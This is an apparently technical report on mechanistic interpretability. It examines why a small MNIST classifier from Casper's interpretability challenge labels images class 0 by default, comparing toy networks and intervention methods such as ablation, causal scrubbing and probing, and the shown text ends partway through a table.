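Training also doesn't always reach the solution that the calculation favors. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) argues that gradient descent on unbalanced data often learns mainly the traits of the majority. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) describes a small run with 24 neurons, five common features of the data and four rare ones. It lists seven neurons as dedicated to a single feature, and all seven respond to common features. The rare features appear in neurons that respond to several features. These were features rather than classes, but the result runs against the calculation.

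### A class in the middle of a scale

Class size is unlikely to explain why the digit classifier has no neurons for one class, because its two classes are nearly equal in size. But under Casper's rule, class 0 is the middle band on a scale of distances.

A single ReLU neuron whose input is a position *s* on a scale computes ReLU(*as* + *b*). Its output is zero on one side of some point and rises steadily on the other, so the neuron can detect either end of the scale but not the middle alone. A signal that is positive only in the middle requires a combination of neurons, such as ReLU(*s* + 1) − 2 ReLU(*s*) + ReLU(*s* − 1), which peaks at *s* = 0 and is zero outside the range −1 to 1.

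A second original calculation shows that excluding both ends is the cheaper method. Suppose class 0 lies at *s* = 0 and class 1 at −1 and 1, and the required margin is 1. Both of these logit differences work:

$$L_A = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s) - 1,$$

$$L_B = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s).$$

Both $L_A$ and $L_B$ give 1, −1 and 1 at the three positions. $L_A$ uses only neurons that push towards class 1, while $L_B$ includes one that pushes towards class 0. Suppose we penalize the squares of each neuron's incoming weight *a* and weight difference *d*, but not the biases. Multiplying *a* and the neuron's bias by a positive factor and dividing *d* by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so the smallest penalty for a neuron is proportional to |*ad*|. The sum of |*ad*| over the neurons is 2 + 2 = 4 for $L_A$ and 2 + 4 = 6 for $L_B$.

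No other arrangement in this layer has a penalty below 4. The logit difference has to fall by at least 2 between −1 and 0 and rise by at least 2 between 0 and 1, so its slope must increase by at least 4. Each neuron changes the slope once, by *d*|*a*|. Neurons with a positive weight difference must therefore contribute at least 4 to this increase, and any neuron with a negative difference adds to the penalty. So every solution with the smallest penalty has neurons for class 1 only, whatever the class sizes.

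Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analyzed gradient descent on the same three points. Their network has an output bias and two ReLU neurons that face opposite ways. They proved that, for suitable starting values and step sizes, the logit difference approaches a growing multiple of 2|*s*| − 1, which has the same shape as $L_A$ and changes sign at ½ and −½. But they fixed both output weights at +1, so a neuron for the middle class was impossible. Their proof shows that training can find the solution by exclusion, but not whether training would find it rather than an alternative like $L_B$ if both were possible.

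The advantage of excluding the two ends over detecting the middle directly also depends on what the earlier layers compute. If they compute |*s*|, the middle of the original scale becomes the low end of the new one, and a single neuron, ReLU(½ − |*s*|), can detect it. If the classes alternate in more than three bands, excluding the two ends is no longer enough to separate them.

### Dead neurons and chance

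A class could also lose its neurons by accident. A ReLU neuron whose total is negative on every training example outputs zero on all of them. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them. Practitioners call such a neuron dead, and it stays that way unless changes in earlier layers revive it. If all the neurons that push towards class 0 die, only class 1 has neurons left.

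*Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025) describes a ten-class network with a ReLU on its output layer in which 33% of that layer's neurons were dead, meaning they never fired. The paper attributes this to class proportions, because 90% of the examples belong to classes other than any given one, so training mostly pushes that class's output down. With two equal classes, the proportion would be 50%, and the pressure should be weaker. In Nguyen and colleagues' network, both neurons can die at once. The network then gives the same answer at all three training points and never recovers.

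In a wide layer, chance alone is unlikely to leave one class without neurons. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) shows that each neuron's output weight keeps its initial sign throughout training, given suitable starting weights. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) uses the same property. If the signs are random, all *m* neurons start with the same sign with probability $1/2^{m-1}$, which is 1 in 8 for four neurons, 1 in 512 for ten and about 1 in two billion for 32. Otherwise, every neuron with one of the two signs would have to die during training. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) reports a toy run with 50 neurons in which some died early but others aligned with each of the two classes.

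A network's starting point can also favour one class. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that an untrained network can assign every input to the same class, depending on its activation function, depth and other design choices. If a network initially assigns every input to class 0, training might only need to add detectors for class 1. But their proof concerns the network before training, and training could still correct the initial imbalance by changing the bias or by building neurons for both classes.

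## Tests that separate the default rule's rival explanations

If every active neuron favours class 1, an interpreter can narrow down the reason by changing the network or its inputs and measuring the change in the logit difference. The four versions of the toy network, which all have a logit difference of −1.5 on an ordinary class 0 input, show what to look for.

Suppose that on a class 1 input, one class-1 neuron has an activation of 2 and the distributed version's fifty small neurons are silent. The logit difference is then 4.5 in the constant-default and upstream versions, 5.25 in the resting-vote version, and 6 in the distributed version. The numbers in the table are logit differences after the test.

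| Test | Constant default | Resting vote | Distributed | Upstream inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the −1.5 on a class 0 input | All from the bias | All from class-1 neurons | All from many small neurons | All from the bias |
| Class 1 input: set class-1 neurons to zero | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Class 1 input: set class-1 neurons to their minimum | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Class 0 input: give the layer's other neurons their class 1 values | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
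| Probe those other neurons for class 0 | May succeed, but the information is idle | May succeed, but the information is idle | Succeeds, and the network uses the information | May succeed, but the information is idle |
| Class 0 input: remove class 0 features from an earlier layer | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Class 1 input: add class 0 material | 4.5 (no change) | 5.25 (no change) | 4.5 (down from 6) | −1.5 (down from 4.5) |
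| Input that no detector responds to | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Retrain the network | No distinct prediction | No distinct prediction | No distinct prediction | No distinct prediction |

No single test separates all four readings, but splitting the score and removing earlier-layer features do so together. A real network may mix the mechanisms, and its results will then fall between those expected under each reading alone.

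### Splitting the score

We split the score by averaging each neuron's activation over many class 0 inputs and multiplying the average by the neuron's weight difference. These products and the difference between the class biases add up exactly to the average logit difference, because the last step of the network is a sum.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for which this split is informative, a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "*x* or not *y*", and at most five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. Of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, only 34 had an appreciable effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed towards "satisfiable".

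The push towards "unsatisfiable" came from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Attention lowered the score for "satisfiable" by an amount that varied little between formulas. A nearly constant signal acts as a bias wherever it comes from, so the last layer of this network fits the constant-default reading. Class size can't explain the default, because half the formulas were satisfiable. The task is asymmetric, however, because one working assignment makes a formula satisfiable, while an unsatisfiable formula with five variables must be false under all 32 assignments.

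The split can mislead because moving a neuron's zero transfers score between the neuron and the bias, as with the shifted neurons earlier. Large contributions can also cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much each component of eighteen language models adds to or subtracts from the score of the predicted word. The subtractions came to a median of seven times the net total. So to tell whether a long list of negative contributions amounts to a class 0 signal, we have to add up all the small contributions, with their signs, and see whether the total is negative.

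The split also can't reveal upstream inhibition, because a silent neuron contributes nothing whether an earlier feature suppressed it or it had nothing to detect.

### Replacing activations

Ablation tests what the network does without a neuron's signal, but the result depends on the value that replaces the signal. Suppose that half the inputs to the constant-default toy belong to class 1, and that A and B each have an activation of 2 on a quarter of all inputs and 0 on the rest. If we set both neurons to zero, the logit difference is always −1.5 and the network classifies every input as class 0. If we set both to their mean of 0.5, the logit difference is always +1.5 and the network classifies every input as class 1. The second result doesn't refute the default rule, because the rule describes what the network does when the feature is absent, and setting a detector to its mean represents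 the feature as partly present.

An ablated neuron should therefore be set to its resting activation. For most ReLU detectors this is zero, which is also their lowest value in the dataset. A tanh neuron's minimum may be its resting value, as in the resting-vote toy, or an extreme it rarely reaches. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) instead uses the neuron's most common activation, which should be close to the resting value for a detector that rarely fires.

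Researchers have disagreed about which replacement does the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) that setting neurons to their mean hurt image classifiers more than setting them to zero. For transformers, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero as the harsher choice, because all components read from and write to a shared stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can disturb later ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

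*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This would hide a default. In the toy with equal classes, the best constants for A and B add up to 0.5, which cancels the bias of −1.5, so the network favors no class.

Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input. If we draw that input at random, half of the toy's class 0 inputs receive activations from class 1 inputs, and the network's answer changes. This shows that the neurons matter, but not what the network does when they don't fire, so to test the default rule we should draw only from class 0 inputs. We should also take the activations of A and B from the same input. If we draw them separately from the whole dataset, both will fire on one trial in sixteen, though they never fire together on a real input.

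However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If A and B always rest at −0.25 on class 0 inputs, resampling from those inputs preserves their contribution and can't distinguish it from a bias. Setting A and B to zero does remove that contribution.

Ablating neurons one at a time will miss a distributed signal. Removing one of the fifty small neurons only moves the logit difference from −1.5 to −1.47. If we give all fifty the values they have on a class 1 input, the difference rises to 0.

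### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a systematic form of resampling in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, and StefanHex used it on the digit classifier. The interpreter first writes down a hypothesis about which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. The algorithm then works backwards from the output. For each part that matters, it takes the activation from another input for which that part should represent the same thing. It takes the other activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change.

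Their example is a network that checks whether either of two numbers exceeds 3. Suppose the hypothesis is that one neuron checks the first number. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so the algorithm may swap that neuron's activation between them even though the inputs differ in everything else.

A hypothesis for the default rule might be that the class-1 neurons represent whether a class 1 feature is present and no other neuron in the layer matters. In the distributed toy, scrubbing then replaces the small neurons' activations on half the class 0 inputs with activations from class 1 inputs. On those inputs, the logit difference rises from −1.5 to 0 and the loss from 0.20 to 0.69, so the hypothesis fails. It passes in the other three versions. To detect upstream inhibition, the interpreter has to add the claim that earlier class 0 detectors don't matter. In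 the upstream toy, scrubbing then switches off the earlier class 0 detector on half the class 0 inputs, so neuron C fires and the network gives the wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that every hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing is a desirable one. Palumbo and colleagues object that the method compares outputs without directly checking whether the intermediate steps match. They wrote two descriptions of what the 34 neurons in their network detect and substituted each for the real activations. The simpler description changed the network's answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, and the more detailed one on at most 1.3%. But the simpler description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, against 18% for the detailed one. Comparing outputs alone would therefore have favoured the description that was less accurate about the neurons.

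Their substitution also tested the default rule by replacing attention's contribution with a constant and setting every neuron to zero except those the description marked as active. The network still gave nearly all its usual answers, as expected if "unsatisfiable" is a constant default. However, they had to set each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting a neuron as active. Without that boost, up to 25% of answers changed under the detailed description and 13.5% under the simpler one. The answer therefore depends on how strongly neurons activate as well as which ones are active.

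### Probing what remains

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. We can look for a distributed class 0 signal by training a probe on the layer without its class 1 neurons.

With two classes, a probe for class 0 is a probe for class 1 with the sign reversed, so it may succeed because the remaining neurons weakly encode class 1 features. A better target is a specific feature of class 0 inputs. For the spam filter, such a feature could be the recipient's name in ordinary mail. Even then, success shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

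Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case of idle information. They trained three transformers to convert a number *N* to base *B* and report the digit at position *D*. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at position 0. The answer follows from a formula,

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

which divides *N* by a power of the base, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by *B*. The transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base. At the place in the network where it processes *D*, linear probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00, where 1 is perfect, and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. It looked as if the network computed the formula step by step and passed the quotient on to the output.

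Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that place with values from a second prompt. If the network passed on the quotient, a second prompt with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the second prompt had a different *D*, the answer switched to that prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. So this route carried only the digit position, even though the quotient could be read there. They note that the network may still compute something like the quotient closer to the output.

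They also ran the probes on untrained copies of the networks and found the intermediate quantities still substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Any probe for class 0 needs the same comparison. If it does better on the trained network, the next step is to swap the remaining neurons' activations between class 0 and class 1 inputs. Only the distributed reading predicts that the logit difference will change.

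### Removing class 0 features from earlier layers

To test for upstream inhibition, we look for earlier neurons that are much more active on class 0 inputs than on class 1 inputs. We then run a class 0 input with those neurons set to the values they have on a class 1 input. The logit difference rises in both the upstream toy and the distributed toy, so we use the last hidden layer to tell them apart. Neuron C switches on there in the upstream toy, while the small neurons switch off in the distributed one.

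But any large change to an earlier layer can disturb later ones and might make a class-1 neuron fire by accident. One control is to change an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) made this comparison in an audio model and found that zeroing class-specific neurons affected classification more than zeroing random ones.

Another control is to check whether the damage is confined to the right class. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppressed the 10% of units in a vision model that responded most selectively to faces, then measured accuracy on four categories of image. It concludes that those units are necessary for recognizing faces and selective for that role. This check isn't possible in a two-class network, because anything that counts against class 0 counts for class 1. A more precise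 intervention is to change only the signal from the suspected class 0 features to the class 1 neurons, much as Darade and Thorat changed a single route.

The satisfiability network probably combines upstream inhibition with its constant default. An assignment satisfies a formula only if it violates none of the clauses. A neuron that detects formulas satisfied by one particular assignment must therefore be inactive whenever the formula contains a clause that the assignment violates. Such a clause is evidence for "unsatisfiable" that acts by suppressing a neuron for "satisfiable". This follows from the logic of the task, but Palumbo and colleagues did not test it directly. Many of the real neurons respond to several assignments, so they fit this description less neatly.

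### Changing the input

We can also add typical class 0 material to a class 1 input without changing the network. Under a pure default, the answer should not change, because the class 1 feature is still present and nothing in the added material counts against it. Under upstream inhibition, the added material can silence the class 1 neuron and reverse the answer. Under the distributed reading, the logit difference in the toy example falls from 6 to 4.5 but the answer stays class 1, so we have to measure the logit difference as well as the answer.

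Added material may also hide or distort the class 1 feature. A suitable control is to add neutral material of the same size in the same place, but some tasks have no neutral material. In the digit classifier, any change to a pixel can alter the distance that determines the correct label. Replacing one clause of a satisfiable formula can make it unsatisfiable, so a change of answer may be correct.

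Unfamiliar inputs directly test the catch-all claim, but they separate the readings as the table describes only when no detector responds to them, and a real unfamiliar input may activate some detectors. If a network assigns static to class 0, it may do so by default, or the static may happen to activate an earlier neuron that suppresses class 1. To tell which, we need to record the activations along with the answer.

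### Retraining

Retraining helps explain why one class has no neurons, which is a separate question from how the finished network chooses class 0. If different random starting values sometimes leave class 1 without neurons instead, chance is a likely cause. If we swap the labels and the neurons stay with the same images, the cause lies in the data. If they stay with label 1, something in the training setup favours that label. Changing the class sizes tests the penalty calculation in the previous section, which predicts that the rarer class will have the neurons.

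Networks trained from different starting values can be very similar. Darade and Thorat searched their three transformers for the connections each needed for most of its accuracy. Of the 18 connections found in any of the three, 17 were found in all of them. But the comparison should include only networks that perform about equally well. Oskin trained eight copies of one language model, and three ended up clearly worse than the rest. By one measure, those three were easier to interpret. Each retrained network also needs its own tests, since networks with the same pattern of output weights can use different mechanisms.

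### How much a missing neuron shows

Research on class-selective neurons asks whether a network needs neurons dedicated to a class in order to recognize it. Morcos and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

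They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the loss on test images increased. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less.

In the distributed toy, equally selective neurons can differ greatly in importance. Neurons A and B and all fifty small neurons have a selectivity of 1, because each responds to only one class. Yet removing A can change the logit difference by 6, while removing a small neuron changes it by 0.03.

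In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2021) pointed out that removing a neuron shows how much a trained network depends on it, not whether the network needed such a neuron in the first place. If several neurons do the same job, removing one may also have no visible effect. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized average selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

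In experiments at Meta AI (2020), a penalty on selectivity cut average selectivity in ResNet18, a standard image network, from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The researchers suggested that selectivity might be like a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it.

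Selectivity might have moved from individual neurons into combinations of neurons, which the penalty didn't act on. To check, Leavitt and Morcos computed the highest selectivity that any weighted combination of neurons could achieve. It fell along with the selectivity of individual neurons, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Near the output, a network can therefore have less selective neurons and still have a highly selective combination of them. The distributed reading describes this situation, and the observation about the digit classifier also concerned a layer near the output.

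Later work gives selective neurons a larger role. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that removing many neurons at once suggested a mild benefit from selectivity that removing single neurons had not shown. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important early in training. In the audio and face experiments described above, selective neurons affected classification where they existed. These findings are compatible with the earlier results because a network can use selective neurons without needing them.

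Finding no class 0 neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network represents nothing about class 0. But none of these studies examined a network whose neurons all favoured one of two classes. They varied selectivity for all classes together, so they don't show how often a network represents one class with dedicated neurons and the other without them.

### Why attribution says little about a default

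Attribution methods, such as the integrated gradients that Kindermans and colleagues tested, may seem a natural way to find evidence for class 0. Integrated gradients scores each part of an input by moving in a straight line from a reference input, or baseline, to the real input and adding up that part's effect on the output at each small step. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to the network's output for the real input minus its output for the baseline.

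If the baseline belongs to class 0, that difference is small. In the constant-default toy, with (0, 0) as the baseline and (3, 3) as the input, the logit difference is −1.5 at both points, so the scores for *x* and *y* sum to zero. Each score is also zero on its own, because A and B are inactive along the whole line between the points. For the class 1 input (4, 1), the same baseline gives scores of 8 for *x* and −2 for *y*, which sum to 6.

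Scores of zero on class 0 inputs don't prove that class 0 is a constant default. In the distributed version, if the baseline activates the fifty small neurons as strongly as the input does, the scores sum to zero even though there is plenty of positive evidence for class 0.

A class 1 baseline gives larger scores, but they depend on which class 1 input we choose. If we compare (3, 3) with (4, 1) in the constant-default toy, *x* scores −2 and *y* scores −4. If we compare it with (1, 4), the two scores swap. Each pair of scores explains why the input differs from one member of class 1. Neither pair identifies evidence for class 0 in the input, because there is none in this version of the network.

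## The digit classifier from which the claim comes

Stefan Heimersheim, who writes as StefanHex, ran several of these tests on the digit classifier itself. His results support the default rule but raise one puzzle about how the network favours class 0. The rule that he and Hobbhahn recovered predicts that the catch-all claim is false.

### The challenge

Casper set the challenge in February 2023 because he thought researchers in mechanistic interpretability too often picked networks and tasks that suited their methods. The challenge covered two small networks, each trained on a secret rule. One was a transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two categories. The other was the digit classifier, whose images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in white on black.

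According to StefanHex, the hints were that the labels were binary, the rule was simple, and the network scored 95.58% on test images. There was also a picture of a handwritten 1, which this report calls the clue.

The classifier is a convolutional network, so its early layers detect the same small patterns at every position in the image. Two such layers reduce the image to 400 numbers. These feed a hidden layer of 200 neurons, which feeds the two logits. The solvers' findings all concern those 200 neurons.

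### A V with class 0 at the corner

For each image, the layer produces 200 activations, which we can treat as a point in a 200-dimensional space. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out the most. Two directions captured about 90% of the variation. Plotted along these, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms.

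The default rule would produce this V shape. If one group of neurons fires on some class 1 images and another group fires on the rest, the images fall along two lines that meet where neither group fires. But the plot leaves out about a tenth of the variation, which could include a weak signal for class 0, so the V doesn't rule out the distributed reading.

To learn what the arms stood for, they generated an image that strongly activated each neuron. Most of the recognizable images showed either a bright 1 or a 1 in negative. The neurons behind the bright 1s dominated the right arm, and those behind the negatives dominated the left arm. When they ran the clue through the network, it landed further out on the right arm than any other image. The furthest image on the left arm was a handwritten 0, which didn't seem to help. They then inverted the clue's brightness to make a dark 1 on a white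 background, and this image lined up with the left arm.

StefanHex calls the inverted clue the "anti-1" and divides the layer into 48 detectors for the 1, 31 for the anti-1, and 121 dead neurons.

### The fitted rule

The solvers then looked for a formula that would separate the classes. The one they settled on gives each image a score,

$$S = \sum_i x_i\,(c_i - 0.5),$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the image, from 0 to 255, and $c_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the clue, from 0 to 1. The rule assigns class 0 when *S* lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and class 1 otherwise. About 17,000 images score above the band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. (One sentence in the write-up's summary gives class 0 for both cases. This is a misprint, since the sentences after it give class 1 for the two extremes.)

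The rule is easier to picture in terms of ink, by which we mean white pixels. Suppose the clue is purely black and white. A pixel on the clue's stroke then adds half its brightness to the score, and a pixel off the stroke subtracts half. Let *D* be the amount of ink off the stroke minus the amount on it, with a fully white pixel counting as 1. Then *S* = −127.5*D*, and the rule assigns class 0 when

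$$60.9 < D < 135.7.$$

So the names of the detectors are a little misleading. Only about a tenth of MNIST's 60,000 training images show a 1, so at least 10,000 of the 17,000 images on the "1" side must show other digits. They are on that side because they have little ink off the stroke. Images at the other end have a lot of ink off the stroke, and a large, bold 0 naturally has an extreme amount, which may be why a 0 was the furthest image on the left arm.

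Casper confirmed that the reference image in his secret distance rule was the clue. For a black and white clue, his band of medium distances is the same as the fitted band. If the clue's stroke contains *C* white pixels, an image differs from it by the ink missing from the stroke plus the ink present elsewhere:

$$(C - \text{ink on the stroke}) + \text{ink off the stroke} = C + D.$$

A distance band therefore closely matches a band in *D*. The match is not exact because real MNIST digits have some grey pixels at their edges.

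The fitted rule agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. That is about as much as we could expect from the correct rule, because the network gets about 4% of test images wrong. StefanHex also attributes the remaining disagreement to the network's errors.

But a correct rule isn't evidence about the mechanism. Casper, who regretted publishing the clue, says one person used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic interpretability. A network could compute the same band with neurons for both classes, as the comparison of $L_A$ and $L_B$ showed. We have to look at this network's neurons to find out how it computes the band.

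### Every neuron pushes the same way

Ayonrinde's observation came from a chart of each neuron's contribution to the two logits, weighted by its typical activation. This is better evidence than a list of output weights, because a large weight on a neuron that never fires has no effect. But the chart doesn't show what the neurons contribute when they are at rest, because a typical activation summarizes many images.

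The remark about "everything else" came directly from this chart. Casper uses nearly the same words in his own account, writing that the network labels whatever it detects or "anti-detects" as 1 and everything else as 0. Both uses of the phrase describe the default rule, which is about how the network sorts MNIST digits. Neither Casper nor StefanHex claims that the network would also assign other kinds of images to class 0.

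### Setting the detectors to zero

Heimersheim added the interventions after the hackathon where he and Hobbhahn worked on the challenge. He expected that setting the detectors to zero would remove their signal, because they respond only to particular patterns. But when he set the anti-1 detectors to zero, the network classified almost all images as class 1. He attributed this to the detectors' baseline being below zero, which means that setting them to zero raises them.

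Taken at face value, the result supports the resting-vote reading. The quiet anti-1 detectors push towards class 0, and without that push most images go to class 1. The result also counts against a constant default in which the detectors rest at zero, because removing such detectors could only have moved images to class 0.

However, the result is hard to reconcile with the architecture. StefanHex lists a ReLU between the 200 neurons and the logits, and a ReLU's output is never negative. If every neuron's weight difference also favours class 1, then setting neurons to zero can't raise the logit difference. So the layer list, the observation about the neurons and the ablation result can't all be true of the same set of activations. The write-up doesn't address this conflict, which could be resolved in several ways.

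One possibility is that the layer list is wrong and the network has no ReLU at that point. The resting detectors would have negative activations, and they would supply some or all of the push towards class 0. Without a ReLU, the 200 neurons and the logits together compute a single weighted sum of the 400 numbers from the convolutional layers. A weighted sum can't exclude both ends of a scale, so the earlier layers would need to have turned the two ends into separate signals. The 121 dead neurons are some evidence against this, because neurons often die when a ReLU follows them. Without one, they would vary with their inputs unless their weights had shrunk to almost nothing.

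Alternatively, the analysis may have multiplied each neuron's total before the ReLU directly by the output weights. Negative totals would then appear to push towards class 0, although the ReLU sets them to zero in the running network. In that case, the shift to class 1 would be an artefact of the calculation, and the network would have a constant default.

Alternatively, setting a neuron to "zero" may have meant setting it to its average. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting each neuron's average over the dataset. On that scale, an inactive detector has a negative value, and setting it to zero raises it to its average. In the toy network of the previous section, the same operation made the network classify every input as class 1. The anti-1 detectors should be inactive on about three quarters of the images, so their average would be well above their inactive value.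 This explanation is compatible with a ReLU, with neurons that all favour class 1, and with the result of the ablation. It too would mean a constant default. However, Heimersheim does not report centring the activations before ablating them.

The last possibility is that some neurons in the anti-1 group might have weight differences that favour class 0 and be active on most images. Setting them to zero would then raise the logit difference even with a ReLU in place. This would undermine the original remark, because these would be neurons for class 0, and Ayonrinde observed that there are none.

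Someone with the network could settle most of this by checking whether it has a ReLU and reading the two final biases. StefanHex rightly calls the biases irrelevant to finding which direction in the layer raises the logit difference, but they matter a great deal to whether class 0 is the default. If there is a ReLU and no weight difference is negative, the final bias must favour class 0, as shown earlier. If there is no ReLU and the bias favours class 1, the neurons' negative contributions must outweigh it for the network to choose class 0.

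### Setting the detectors to their minimum

Heimersheim next set each detector to its lowest activation on any image in the dataset. This avoids the problem with zero, since a detector's minimum is close to its resting value wherever zero lies. He divided the images into those more similar to the 1 and those more similar to the anti-1, and ablated each group of detectors separately.

| Detectors at their minimum | Images more like the 1 | Images more like the anti-1 |
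|---|---|---|
| 48 detectors for the 1 | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Barely any effect |
| 31 detectors for the anti-1 | Barely any effect | Accuracy falls to about 50% |
| Both groups | Accuracy destroyed | Accuracy destroyed |

Here accuracy means the share of images on which the network keeps its original answer. The results show that each group matters almost only for the images it is supposed to detect, and confirm that the two groups do separate jobs, as the V suggested.

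The network probably reaches 50% by classifying every image as class 0, although Heimersheim describes this figure as random chance. If both groups are at their minimum and the other 121 neurons are indeed dead, nothing in the layer varies, so the logit difference is the same for every image. If every neuron also favours class 1, this difference is no higher than the lowest one before the ablation, which belonged to a class 0 image. The network then classifies every image as class 0, which matches its original classification only for images that were already class 0, roughly half of the dataset.

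The default rule predicts this result, while the pure distributed reading predicts a smaller drop in accuracy. If other neurons carried a positive signal for class 0, class 0 images would still have that signal and be classified correctly. Class 1 images would lose their own signal without gaining one for class 0, which leaves a tie. If about half of these ties went to class 1, accuracy would fall only to about 75%.

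As in the toy network, this test can't separate a constant default from a resting vote.

### Scrubbing the whole layer

Casper found causal scrubbing the most compelling part of the solution. Heimersheim's hypothesis divided the images into three regions by their score. The 1 detectors are active in the right region and the anti-1 detectors in the left. Neither group is active in the middle, where the rule gives class 0. The 121 dead neurons are inactive in all three regions.

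He then replaced the activations of all 200 neurons at once, in whatever way the hypothesis said should make no difference:

- The dead neurons received their activations on a random image.
- Detectors that should be quiet received their activations on another random image for which they should also be quiet.
- Detectors that should be active received their activations on an image with a similar score.

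The network kept 93% to 94% of its original answers. Heimersheim varied how closely the active detectors' scores had to match, from within 0.01% to within 10%, and the share of answers kept fell below 93% only when he allowed differences of more than 1%. He concluded that about 6% of the network's behaviour doesn't fit the hypothesis. Much of that 6% may come from images on which the fitted rule and the network already disagree, since the rule determines which activations may replace which.

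This result is the strongest evidence against the distributed reading, because the 121 supposedly dead neurons are the most obvious place to look for a faint class 0 signal. Slightly over half of all images are class 1, so slightly over half of the class 0 images, or about a quarter of the dataset, had these neurons' activations replaced with those from a class 1 image. If the network had relied on a class 0 signal in the dead neurons, all of those images would have lost it. Even if half of them had still been classified correctly by luck, the loss in accuracy would have been about 12%, twice what Heimersheim found.

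Scrubbing also tested whether the class 0 answer depends only on the detectors being inactive. For a class 0 image, scrubbing can take the 1 detectors' activations from an image on the anti-1 side and the anti-1 detectors' activations from an image on the 1 side. All the live neurons then have activations from class 1 images, but under the hypothesis the answer should still be class 0. If each group's activations come from a single image and the two images are drawn independently, this happens to about 12% of class 0 images.

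However, those images make up about 6% of the dataset, and about the same share of answers changed. The average alone therefore can't prove that the network handled them correctly. A separate count for these mixed cases would test the default rule more sharply than the overall figure does.

### What silences the detectors

All of these interventions changed the last hidden layer. None of them changed the convolutional layers, so none tested for upstream inhibition.

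The fitted rule suggests that some kind of suppression takes place. Adding ink to an image on the 1 side, away from the clue's stroke, changes the answer from class 1 to class 0 once *D* passes 60.9. If no neuron in the last hidden layer favours class 0, the added ink can only have this effect by making the 1 detectors less active, either through negative weights from earlier neurons that respond to it or through some less direct route.

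But if we keep adding that ink, *D* eventually passes 135.7 and the answer returns to class 1, because the anti-1 detectors are now active. So the ink isn't a class 0 feature in the ordinary sense. It turns off one group of detectors and activates the other, and class 0 is the range with enough ink to turn off the first group but too little to activate the second. In the upstream toy, the suppressing feature only ever counted towards class 0.

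To apply the earlier-layer test from the previous section here, we would take the neurons that respond most to ink off the stroke and replace their values with those from a thin 1. If the 1 detectors still stayed inactive, the image must have lacked something required to activate them, such as ink on the stroke itself.

### Blank, white and noisy images

The fitted rule also predicts what happens to images that aren't digits. The table assumes that the clue's stroke contains 50 white pixels out of the image's 784.

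| Image | *D* | Score *S* | Distance from the clue | Class under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
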